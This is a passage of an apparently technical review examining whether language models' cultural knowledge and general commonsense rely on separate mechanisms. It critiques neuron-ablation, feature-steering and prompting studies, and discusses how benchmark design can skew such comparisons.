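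The models also kept more of their cultural knowledge than the multiple-choice results suggest. Yamamoto and colleagues gave them BLEnD's short-answer questions in local languages, where guessing rarely helps. After ablation, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 51% to 43%, a loss of about a sixth of its correct answers. Llama lost more than half of its correct answers, and the other four models lost between 17% and 25% of theirs. The marking was lenient, counting a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, but the same rule applied before and after ablation. Some of the drop on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions may therefore reflect damage to the models' ability to choose among options rather than to their knowledge of the customs.

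Random neurons are also a weak comparison, because a neuron picked at random is unlikely to contribute much to any answer. A better comparison would be to switch off an equal number of the neurons that matter most for another subject, such as chemistry, and measure how much cultural scores fall.

Results with a looser cut-off do support some specialisation. When Yamamoto and colleagues switched off the top 3% of MLP neurons in Gemma 3 12B instead of the top 1%, the BLEnD score fell by only another 2.6 points while the CommonsenseQA score fell by another 5.9, so the neurons beyond the top 1% were no longer especially cultural.

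### Do cultural questions explain the loss in commonsense?

Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the drop on CommonsenseQA to questions like the one about ferrets in Great Britain, which require cultural knowledge. If that is the whole explanation, it is possible to work out how many such questions the test would need. Suppose that ablation hurts cultural questions in CommonsenseQA as much as those in BLEnD and leaves the rest alone. Then, roughly,

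share of cultural questions = share lost on CommonsenseQA / share lost on BLEnD

For Gemma 3 12B, this gives 8/67, or about 12%, which is believable. For Llama, it gives 44/80, or 55%. Both models took the same test, so the share of cultural questions can't differ between them. Using the losses on CulturalBench instead gives 25% and 59%, which still conflict.

The explanation may therefore be enough for Gemma, but it isn't enough for Llama, so ablation must also have damaged Llama's answers to ordinary commonsense questions. Auditing CommonsenseQA for cultural content would show directly whether scores on the non-cultural questions fell too.

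### What the neurons respond to

The highest-scoring neuron in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 29% of the BLEnD items that the model answered confidently and correctly. Those items covered many topics and countries. A neuron that marked a question as cultural should have helped with most of them. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent particular cultural concepts instead. But the pattern doesn't show that these concepts are only cultural. A neuron for sweet foods, for example, would also help with some items, such as those about Algerian desserts and Korean snacks, and not with others.

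Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their search with NormAd's etiquette questions and selected 7,989 neurons. Only 1,347 of these were among the 8,087 they had selected with BLEnD. Switching off the NormAd neurons still lowered the BLEnD score from 64% to 47%. The researchers see this as evidence that the same neurons can hold both cultural knowledge and values.

The neurons selected using two cultural tests were mostly different, even though both sets affected both tests. Finding different neurons for a cultural test and a commonsense test therefore would not by itself show that the abilities are separate in the opening section's third sense, in which each ability relies on different neurons.

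Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries. Related cultures share some neurons, but not consistently. On average across the six models, switching off Mexico's neurons hurt answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. Switching off Indonesia's neurons had its second-largest effect on answers about West Java, which is part of Indonesia. But switching off China's neurons affected answers about Spain second most, and affected answers about South Korea less than those about most other places.

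### Training only part of the network

These results determined which modules were trained in the opening section's experiment, where Gemma 3 12B lost cultural knowledge while learning English comprehension. The two comprehension tests were QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The culture-rich modules were seven MLP modules in layers 7 and 9 to 14. The culture-free modules were mostly attention modules, plus a few MLP modules near the end of the network.

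The difference between them depended on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Training culture-rich modules | Training culture-free modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Almost no effect on cultural scores | Almost no effect on cultural scores |
| 0.00003 | Cultural scores fell | Little effect on cultural scores |
| 0.00005 | Cultural scores fell early in training | Cultural scores fell later in training |

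Training the culture-rich modules at the highest learning rate also failed to improve QNLI performance. A lower learning rate therefore protected cultural knowledge without the need to locate it.

The two groups of modules differ in more than their number of cultural neurons. MLP modules in the early and middle layers may also hold much other factual knowledge, so training them might damage knowledge of all kinds. Yamamoto and colleagues did not test for this, since they used only BLEnD, CulturalBench, QNLI and MRPC after training. If CommonsenseQA scores had also fallen, the culture-rich modules would seem to store general knowledge, not just cultural knowledge.

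A regional developer would want the reverse experiment, which teaches the model local customs through chosen modules and then tests its commonsense. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest adding new customs through the non-cultural neurons in culture-rich modules to preserve existing knowledge, but leave this to future work.

### Another method finds neurons elsewhere

Namazifard and Galke, in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active on text from one culture and quiet on text from others. They recorded how often each MLP neuron had a positive value on texts from six cultures, each tied to one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. They divided each neuron's six rates by their sum, to get shares p_m that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

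H = −Σ p_m × log(p_m)

A neuron equally active on all six cultures has the highest possible entropy, about 1.79. One active on 30% of Persian tokens and 1% of the tokens from each of the other five cultures has an entropy of about 0.64. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They then removed any that a similar search on Wikipedia text had identified as specific to the culture's language.

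On average, 57% of the culture neurons remained after removing language neurons. In four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, most were in the upper layers, while CULNIG's were in the early and middle ones. Switching off one culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting text from that culture and had little effect on its predictions for other cultures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining neurons accounted for about 76% of this effect.

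Namazifard and Galke measured damage only by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts each next token. A model can get worse at predicting Danish proverbs or slang and still know what Danes eat at Christmas. They acknowledge that tests on practical tasks are still needed. They also report that no neuron was specific to all six cultures, but a method that selects neurons active on few cultures would be unlikely to find one.

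Yamamoto and colleagues tried to reproduce these results in Gemma 3 12B and failed. After they excluded language neurons, only 60 Danish and 80 German culture neurons remained. Switching off the remaining neurons barely changed perplexity for any culture or performance on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. They suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. But they used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, while Namazifard and Galke used the base version, and settings such as the length of the texts may also have differed.

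*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the entropy method. The researchers tested three 7-billion-parameter models, which take images as well as text, on questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups. They asked every question in English to reduce the influence of language-specific neurons. When they chose neurons by entropy, switching off a culture's neurons in any of the three models hurt performance on that culture's questions barely more than on other cultures' questions.

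They had more success with a rule that compares how often a neuron is active on its top two cultures. With this rule, switching off 1% of neurons lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.5 points on the target culture and 0.6 on the others. The drops were 4.3 and 0.7 points in Pangea, but only 1.4 and 0.6 in LLaVA. The different rules also selected neurons in different layers, so claims about where a model keeps its cultural knowledge depend heavily on how researchers search for it. None of these activity-based searches tested general commonsense.

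### The order in which a model works out an answer

Cultural knowledge may not be stored in one place in a model, because answering a question about a custom takes several steps. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to follow these steps from layer to layer. They trained a second model, a decoder, to describe the first model's hidden states in words, then used it to interpret those states as the first model answered questions from BLEnD and a second cultural dataset.

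One question was about snacks at South Korean shopping malls. The decoder's descriptions of the early layers were irrelevant. By layer 8 they mentioned a snack, and from layer 10 to layer 14 they placed it in Japan. Korean snacks appeared at layer 18, and hotteok, the filled pancake that the model gave as its answer, appeared at layer 22. Across all the questions, the decoder tended to describe the topic first, then the culture and then the answer.

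In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the right culture first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for BLEnD questions about China and 13.2 for the United States, but only at layer 21.9 for Algeria. At earlier layers, the decoder often produced a wider region, such as North Africa, or a neighbour, such as Morocco. Its most common wrong answer was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma 3 4B.

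This order suggests that cultural questions share their early steps with other questions, since a model has to recognise that a question is about snacks whether or not it is about Korea. But Yu and colleagues didn't trace everyday commonsense questions. The decoder is also a language model, so some of its mentions of Japan could come from its own training rather than the hidden state. To check that it was using the hidden state, the researchers gave it states from science questions, and its output matched the first model's explanations much less closely. The decoder is therefore unlikely to be inventing everything, but the study didn't test whether changing the hidden states would change the answers.

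### Language and shared concepts

A model might also process the same custom differently in different languages. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, examined this in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They translated 50 BLEnD questions into seven languages or national varieties and asked each of them about seven countries. For every question, they drew a map of the features that contributed to the answer and the strength of the connections between them. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can often link to a recognisable concept. They measured the overlap between two maps by adding up the smaller strength of each connection and dividing by the sum of the larger ones:

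overlap = Σ min(x_i, y_i) / Σ max(x_i, y_i)

Questions in American English about the United States and the United Kingdom had an overlap of 0.56. Asking the same questions about South Korea in Korean and in English gave an overlap of only 0.01. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model's processing depends more on a question's language than on the culture it is about.

Some of this difference is expected, because the model has to read and produce different words in each language. The researchers also didn't test which of the connections mattered. CULNIG's results suggest that languages share more than the overlap implies, since the neurons it found with English questions also affected answers in local languages. Even so, studies comparing the neurons behind cultural and commonsense answers should ask both kinds of question in the same language. Otherwise, they may identify neurons specific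 to a language rather than to a kind of knowledge.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study individual concepts, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Using 4,334 statements about 22 countries, the team selected the features whose activity gave the most information about which country a statement described.

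Some of these features were specific to one country, such as one for Indian cuisine and institutions. But Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and 18 of the 22 countries shared a feature for tea. Tea and olives are ordinary concepts that general commonsense also involves. A model that knows about English tea-drinking seems to combine a general concept of tea with something about England. This suggests that the two abilities share some building blocks, even if particular combinations are cultural. Ablating the tea feature and then asking the model both cultural and commonsense questions would test this.

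### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Khanuja and colleagues also used the features to change what models write. They added a vector for the target country to the hidden state:

h_new = h_old + α × v

The vector v represents how the country's features differ from the average of the other countries, and α sets the steering strength. For Gemma 2 9B, two language models judged the steered creative writing against what the model wrote when the prompt only named the country. They rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. It also contained rarer cultural details in 53% of comparisons, against 17% for the ordinary prompt.

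Khanuja and colleagues take this as a sign that models have cultural knowledge they don't use with ordinary prompts. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because they chose α for each country partly by whether it beat the prompt. They also checked only that the text stayed fluent, so a steered model could have got worse at everyday inference without their noticing.

A larger study examines this gap between knowing and answering in 18 models, including the 2026 families Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, used 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions from Greek to Finnish and Mesopotamian. They tested each model in three ways:

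- They gave it a name and role without naming the culture, and trained a simple classifier to identify the culture from the hidden state.
- They asked it to choose the right name for a role from the ten traditions' names.
- They asked it to produce the name itself.

| Model | Culture identified from hidden state | Right name chosen | Right name produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
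| Phi-4 14B | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Guessing would give about 10% in the first two columns, but a classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 60%. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well but fail when they put this knowledge into words. They also found that swapping hidden states between prompts about different cultures changed which culture's name the model preferred, mainly when the swap was in the last quarter of the network.

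A simpler explanation is that the first two tests give the model the right name, while the third requires the model to recall it. Someone may recognise Ukko as Finnish and still be unable to name the Finnish sky god. The first test shows that the model links the name to the culture, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contains the name when the model needs to recall it. Late swaps are also likely to change the answer no matter where the model retrieved the name, because by then the hidden state is close to the final output.

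The wrong answers fit a failure of memory better than a consistent bias towards Greek myth. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, the five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. A model that replaced every sky god with Zeus would have given the same answer more often.

The results show that a low score for cultural knowledge can depend heavily on the task. Gemma 4 31B chose the right name 95% of the time but produced it only 43% of the time. The same gap may exist for general commonsense, but the study has no everyday questions to test this. If the gap exists there too, recall would be a general ability that limits both scores, and better recall would raise both without adding cultural knowledge.

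### The missing half of the experiment

None of these studies switched off neurons chosen for general commonsense and then tested cultural knowledge, which is also needed to show a double dissociation.

As the opening section explained, a single shared resource can't account for two kinds of damage if the first hurts the model more on one test and the second hurts it more on another. One of CULNIG's own checks comes close to showing this pattern. The table compares CULNIG's usual selection of neurons in Gemma 3 12B with the selection made without step 2.

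| Neurons switched off | Number | BLEnD | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2% | 79.7% |
| Usual selection | 8,087 | 37.9% | 75.1% |
| Selection without step 2 | 6,494 | 39.7% | 70.1% |

The usual selection did slightly more damage to BLEnD than the second selection, which did more damage to CommonsenseQA. This is only weak evidence against a single resource behind both abilities, because the difference on BLEnD is less than two points and on CulturalBench it goes very slightly the other way. The extra neurons in the second selection also probably help with reading options and following instructions, since step 2 is meant to remove such neurons. The result may therefore separate cultural knowledge from the ability to take a multiple-choice test, rather than from commonsense.

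A proper reverse test would apply the same method to commonsense questions with no cultural content. The researchers would subtract each neuron's score when the model sees only the answer options, select as many neurons as in the cultural set, switch them off, and test the model on both abilities. If commonsense scores fell sharply and cultural scores barely changed, the two abilities would depend on at least partly different neurons. If both fell, cultural answers would seem to rely on general commonsense, even though commonsense doesn't rely much on cultural neurons. That would fit the third position in the opening section, that a model stores customs separately but needs general inference to use them.

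## Prompting experiments that separate knowing a norm from reasoning with it

A prompting experiment changes only the text a model receives, not its weights, so differences in its answers come from the prompt or from chance. Researchers can set an ordinary question in another country, give the model a norm it may not know, or tell it to work through a problem in steps. The method also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, so researchers can test stronger models than in the neuron studies.

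### General facts placed in a country

If general commonsense is separate from cultural knowledge, a model should answer "True" to the claim that water freezes when cooled, whether the question mentions Kenya or the United States. Shen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with eight models, all long outdated. They took 1,000 true statements from GenericsKB, a collection of sentences such as "Dogs bark", and asked the models whether each was true or false in a given country. The table shows how often five of the models answered "True" in English, as a percentage of valid answers.

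| Model | US | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 65 | 68 | 72 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43 | 26 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Vicuna 7B | 99 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Vicuna 13B | 69 | 73 | 74 | 72 | 71 |

The choice of country changed GPT-4's score by at most 1.1 points, while Llama 2 7B scored 43% for the United States and 26% for China.

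Because every statement was true, a model that always answers "True" would score 100%, and one that tends to reject generalisations would score badly regardless of its knowledge. That tendency probably explains why the larger Vicuna model scored below the smaller one. The larger model rejected a statement that most parakeets have metabolisms, on the grounds that this depends on the species.

Adding false statements would show whether mentioning China makes the model more cautious or damages its commonsense. Llama 2 7B answered "True" to 43% of the true statements for the United States and 26% for China. Suppose it also answered "True" to 23% of false statements for the United States, a gap of 20 points. If its rate on false statements fell to 6% for China, the gap would still be 20 points, so the model would tell true from false as well as before and just agree less often. If that rate stayed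 at 23%, the gap would shrink to three points, and mentioning China would have damaged the model's commonsense.

Shen and colleagues also asked models to choose the one country, out of five, where a statement was most likely to be true. One statement was that accidents can happen to anyone. Overall, the models chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. GPT-4 chose the United States 59% of the time and Kenya 12%, although it had accepted general statements equally often for both, so its choice seems to show which country it defaults to when no answer is better than another. The researchers also discarded replies that gave the best answer, which is that the statement holds everywhere. The default also depended on the language of the prompt. GPT-4 chose China 20% of the time in English and 73% in Chinese.

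### Three norms in one question

*CultureForest* tests whether models can apply cultural norms to a situation, unlike experiments that put general knowledge in a cultural setting. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions, and each is based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs.

In one question, a young man at a family engagement party in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. The norms are to gesture and touch people only with the right hand, to avoid contact with the opposite sex beyond an initial handshake, and never to wink at them. In three of the four answer options, he breaks one of these norms by shaking her hand with his left hand, putting a hand on her shoulder, or winking at her. In the fourth, he puts his right hand on his chest and greets her with a smile. A model can be given the same question in three formats.

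- **Easy:** It picks the best of the four options. Guessing gives 25%.
- **Medium:** It judges each option separately as appropriate or not and must get all four right. Tossing a coin for each gives about 6%.
- **Hard:** It writes its own answer. A small model trained for the purpose then judges whether the answer satisfies, violates or doesn't address each norm, which gives a score from −100 to 100.

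The table shows results for some of the leading models of early 2026, since overtaken, and for several older or smaller ones.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
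| Mistral 7B | 82.3 | 3.5 | 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80.4 | 0.5 | 28.0 |

The researchers conclude that models are better at comparing options than at judging them individually. But part of the drop from Easy to Medium occurs because a model must judge all four options correctly. If it judges each option correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability p⁴. GPT-5.2's score of 53% would then mean that it judges about 85% of individual options correctly.

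Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini scored below chance on Medium. The researchers rule out badly formatted answers and attribute these scores to limited reasoning or knowledge. But a model that calls every option appropriate, or every option inappropriate, scores zero regardless of what it knows. Since both models scored over 80% on Easy, a tendency to give every option the same label seems a more likely explanation than lack of knowledge.

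The Hard scores are lower mainly because answers are incomplete. An answer gets 1 point for satisfying a strict norm, loses half a point for not addressing it, and loses a full point for violating it. (Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much.) By the judging model's estimates, GPT-5.2 satisfied 66.0% of strict norms, didn't address 33.5% and violated 0.5%:

0.660 − 0.5 × 0.335 − 0.005 ≈ 0.49

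This is about 49 on the scale, and nearly all of the missing 51 points come from norms the answers didn't address. Someone who knows Afghan customs well and is asked how to greet a cousin might also not mention that one shouldn't wink.

### Splitting success into knowing and using

To find out why models fail, the researchers also tested whether each model knew the norms. A model counted as knowing a norm if it judged the norm true and a reversed version of it false. Let K be the share of a question's three norms that the model knows, and let Y = 1 if it answers the question correctly in the Medium format. Then

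P(Y = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | K = k) × P(K = k)

where k can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The term P(K = k) describes how much the model knows, and P(Y = 1 | K = k) describes how well it does with that much knowledge. Here is an example with invented numbers for two models.

| Norms known | Model A: share of questions | Model A: accuracy | Model B: share of questions | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
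| One | 15% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Two | 35% | 50% | 35% | 60% |
| All three | 45% | 65% | 30% | 75% |

Multiplying each share by its accuracy and adding the results gives an overall accuracy of 52.3% for model A and 56.5% for model B. Model B knows fewer norms but uses them better, as GPT-5.2 did among the leading models. If model A learned every norm and its accuracy in the last row held, its overall accuracy would reach only 65%.

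The published results compare questions where the model knows at least two of the norms with questions where it knows at most one. Leading models were more accurate on the first group. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, knowing more of the norms made almost no difference at 0.8 and 2 billion parameters but a clear difference from 4 billion upwards. The researchers interpret this change as the point at which models begin to reason with the norms they know.

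This grouping probably makes reasoning look worse than it is. Each wrong option breaks a single norm, so a model can fail because it doesn't know that one norm. A model that knows the rules about hands and touching, but not the one about winking, may approve of the wink. In the invented example, model A knows at least two norms for 80% of questions, and more than half of its failures on those questions occur where it is missing one norm.

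Models can also answer correctly without knowing the norms, and larger models do so more often. One question describes an informal gathering at a café in Kyiv, where a man suggests greeting everyone in a particular order. The local norm is that there is no set order. DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't mention this norm, but it correctly judged the suggestion too formal for a relaxed gathering and therefore inappropriate. In a question about Nepal, Claude Sonnet 4 objected to reopening a price negotiation after a deal, partly because most business cultures would see this as bad faith.

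In these cases, general social inference produced the right answer to a cultural question. This supports the third position in the opening section, that using cultural knowledge depends on general ability, although the researchers chose the cases as illustrations. If regional alignment damaged this kind of inference, a model's scores on cultural tests could therefore fall even if it forgot no customs.

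### Supplying the norms

Putting all three norms in the prompt gives the model all the knowledge it needs, which avoids the problem with the grouping. In *CultureForest*, this consistently raised Medium scores. The leading models gained similar amounts and kept roughly the same ranking. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the gains grew with size at first and then levelled off. *CultureForest* concludes that larger models are limited more by how they use norms than by whether they know them.

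That doesn't show that the difficulty is cultural. Applying three rules at once to a long scene is hard whatever the rules are about, and the researchers deliberately added distracting details. A useful control would replace the norms with three made-up rules, such as those of a chess club. If models made as many mistakes with these, the main difficulty would be general inference. If they made fewer, norms they had learned about other places were probably interfering in the original test.

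Tonga and colleagues supplied knowledge that matched the questions less closely. They had GPT-4o write if–then statements about daily life in five countries and linked these into chains of actions, such as the steps of a wedding. For each question in two tests of customs, IndoCulture and ArabCulture, they automatically retrieved either the five most similar statements or one chain to add to the prompt. They tested 12 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The average score changed by −1.5 to +1.2 points, depending on the test and the kind of text added.

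The effect may be small partly because the statements often described the wrong place. Egypt was the only Arab country of the five, while ArabCulture covers 13. The gains may not have come from the cultural content, either. Egyptian annotators judged 57% of the English statements to be specific to Egypt, but only 13% of the Arabic ones. Yet the Arabic statements raised the ArabCulture average by 0.4 points, while the English ones lowered it by 0.7. In some cases the extra text lowered scores substantially, as when the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49% on ArabCulture to between 37% and 40%.

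The chains helped more with writing stories. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote in English about China, Indonesia and Egypt, the chains raised the stories' average rating for cultural relevance by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. A story can use almost any relevant detail, whereas a test question usually requires a particular one.

### Facts that models know but don't combine

In *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for where reasoning about a culture fails. Most of their test's 27,000 questions about eight Asian countries require several steps. They took English questions that a model had answered wrongly, 232 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 271 for Qwen3-30B, and split each question into three to eight sub-questions, each about a single piece of knowledge. The model answered these, then retried the original question with its answers in view.

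| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sub-question wrong | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| All sub-questions right, original question still wrong | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| All sub-questions right, original question now right | 35.3% | 18.5% |

The most common problem for both models was a wrong answer to a sub-question, which usually points to missing knowledge. When Claude got all the sub-questions right, it also got the original question right 93% of the time, compared with 63% for Qwen. So Claude could nearly always combine the relevant facts once the sub-questions had identified them. It had more trouble working out which facts it needed from the original question alone.

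Some of these corrections may be luck, because Zheng and colleagues chose questions the models had already failed, and a model whose answers vary would get some of them right on a second attempt anyway. Correct answers can also mislead, since 5% to 20% of those from commercial models came with an explanation that contradicted or omitted the knowledge the question was meant to test.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses much simpler facts. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit if the user is American. The study covers ten countries and tests several open models of up to 32 billion parameters, as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

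When asked, the best model in each family could identify the user's country about 80% of the time from one hint and almost always from two. But the models used that country's units much less reliably. Telling them to infer the user's background before answering closed most or all of this gap for the larger models, though smaller ones still struggled.

A lack of knowledge can't explain most of these failures, because the models could identify the country and presumably knew which units people use there. They may have failed to connect the two, or just used a default. With no hints, the models that guessed a country usually chose the United States, yet they mostly answered in metric units. Human annotators who played the chatbot also made mistakes, getting over 85% right for users from their own country and a little over 75% for American users.

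### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If models mainly have trouble applying norms, they should do better when they reason before answering, as they do in mathematics. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on CulturalBench and on a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows its results alongside those of Tonga and colleagues and *CultureForest*.

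| Model | Test | Change with reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | IndoCulture | −3.8 on average |
| The same 12 models | ArabCulture | −4.6 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CultureForest, Medium | −3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CultureForest, Hard | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | CulturalBench | +2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | CulturalBench | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | CulturalBench | +4.6 |
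| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Competition mathematics | +32.7 |

Nearly all of the loss on ArabCulture came from the three instruction-tuned models, which fell from between 49% and 57% to about 34%, roughly what guessing gives. The other nine models lost only 0.2 points on average. Tonga and colleagues take their results to mean that cultural commonsense relies more on intuition and context than on step-by-step logic, but this pattern suggests a simpler explanation specific to those three models.

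The three models' new scores were also almost identical, at 34.2%, 34.3% and 34.4%. The base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 34.3% on the same test with step-by-step reasoning and with every kind of added text. A model probably gets about this score by always choosing the same letter. The instruction-tuned models therefore seem to have stopped giving usable answers, rather than reasoned their way to the wrong custom. On IndoCulture, five of the 12 models improved, and the two versions of Gemma 2 9B accounted for two-thirds of the total loss.

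Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to dismiss, since the model is much stronger and its scores were far from chance. Each score averages three attempts per question. In the Medium format, reasoning lowered this average but raised the share of questions Claude got right at least once from 55% to 62%. Reasoning seems to have made its answers less consistent, which gave it more chances to be right by luck but may also have helped it solve some questions it would otherwise have missed. Across the other models in *CultureForest*, reasoning modestly improved scores and widened the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries in the Easy and Medium formats.

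*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) also found only limited gains from step-by-step prompts. In its test, models judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, he didn't buy bedding, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. Models adapted to Southeast Asia and culture-aware prompts did better, so the researchers conclude that most failures come from missing regional knowledge.

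The design of the test makes this result likely. Chomphooyod and colleagues kept only items that two simpler models got wrong, one of which was a strong language-inference model with little knowledge of the region. This removed many items that general inference alone could solve, leaving fewer on which better inference could help.

### Reasoning in the culture's own language

Step-by-step reasoning may help more on cultural questions when it is in a language tied to the culture. Ye and colleagues trained open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to choose which language to reason in. They first taught each model to reason in 30 languages, using translations of its own reasoning on 200 questions. They then had the model answer cultural questions twice, reasoning once in English and once in a language associated with the culture, and trained it on whichever reasoning led to the better answer.

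After training, CulturalBench scores with reasoning rose by 1.9 points for Qwen3 4B, 3.3 for the 14B model and 0.7 for the 32B model. The models also recalled facts more accurately. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check the cultural facts in the models' reasoning. For the 14B model, the share of correct facts rose from 49% to 55%, while the number of facts per answer fell from 3.4 to 2.8. They conclude that models access knowledge about a culture more accurately in its own language, and that this advantage persists in larger models.

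The training may have improved recall in another way. The researchers had a language model choose between two pieces of reasoning by scoring how well each answer matched known cultural facts, so the training rewarded accurate recall in any language. The 32B model improved by 1.7 points on CulturalBench when it answered without reasoning, more than it gained with reasoning, and the language of its reasoning can't explain that improvement. The language of reasoning is a better explanation for the 14B model's results, since that model improved by only 0.6 points without reasoning.

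Other evidence on language is mixed. When Shen and colleagues hid the country in statements about customs, GPT-4 identified Kenya 45% of the time in English and 61% in Swahili. Part of that gain may come from the language, since a prompt in Swahili makes Kenya a more likely guess. But on multiple-choice questions about customs in Kenya, GPT-4's score fell from 53% in English to 45% in Swahili. Tonga and colleagues found that GPT-4o's statements about China were more often specific to China when it wrote in English (81%) than in Chinese (59%).

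### Recall or inference?

The small gains from step-by-step reasoning don't show that recall is the bottleneck, because reasoning prompts can disrupt the format of answers, as they probably did on ArabCulture. Reasoning can also help with recall. The Qwen3 models in Ye and colleagues' study listed cultural facts as they reasoned, so a gain could come from recalling a custom that the model would have missed if it had answered directly.

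Whether models lack knowledge or fail to apply it also seems to depend on the question. Missing knowledge was the most common problem in *MMA-ASIA*, and reasoning can't supply a fact that a model lacks, such as the existence of Golden Pillow durians. The errors with units of measurement were mostly failures to apply knowledge the models had. *CultureForest* falls in between, since supplying the norms helped but models still had trouble using them.

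Supplying the norms and asking for reasoning, separately and together, would help distinguish the two. Each question would appear in four versions, and the important quantity is

(norms and reasoning − norms only) − (reasoning only − neither)

where each term is the accuracy for that version. A positive result would mean that reasoning helps more once the model has the norms, so that it mainly supports inference. A negative one would suggest that reasoning mainly helps the model to recall them, provided that scores with the norms aren't already close to 100%.

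This would still leave open whether the inference is the same as in everyday commonsense. Ye and colleagues argue that cultural reasoning and mathematics are decoupled, because two small models that DeepSeek trained to reason had opposite strengths. The one based on Qwen scored 60% on school mathematics and 39% on CulturalBench, while the one based on Llama scored 40% and 57%. A single general ability can't explain both results, but the Llama model may simply have more knowledge of different cultures. Mathematics is also a poor substitute for commonsense about how people behave at a party. Running the four versions with the chess-club rules as well would be a closer test, because those rules require the same kind of social reasoning but no cultural knowledge.

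## How benchmark design changes the answer

The same change in a model can look harmless on one benchmark and damaging on another. Separate abilities can look entangled if a benchmark registers a change in one as a change in the other, and entangled abilities can look separate if it misses a real change. Many benchmark designers do little to guard against either error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

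### Cultural questions in general tests

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects that developers often use to measure general ability. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked how many MMLU questions depend on knowing a particular place. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people read each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers thought the answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. This was true of 792 questions, or 28%.

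| Subject group | Questions checked | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 2–3% |
| Medicine | 350 | 5% |
| Business | 200 | 18% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 35% |
| Humanities | 650 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64% |

Most of these questions are about the West. 86.5% of the culture labels were for Western culture, and 84.9% of the region labels were for North America or Europe. The 28% figure is broad, however, because more than half of the 792 questions require only geographical knowledge. About 12% of the sample requires cultural knowledge, alone or with something else.

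Cultural questions in a general benchmark can make cultural training appear to harm general knowledge. Tiny Aya, the small model that Sahu and colleagues trained on cultural examples, lost 1.6 points on Global MMLU. If 28% of the questions are culturally sensitive, a drop of about six points on those alone would explain the whole loss, and the model's other knowledge could be intact.

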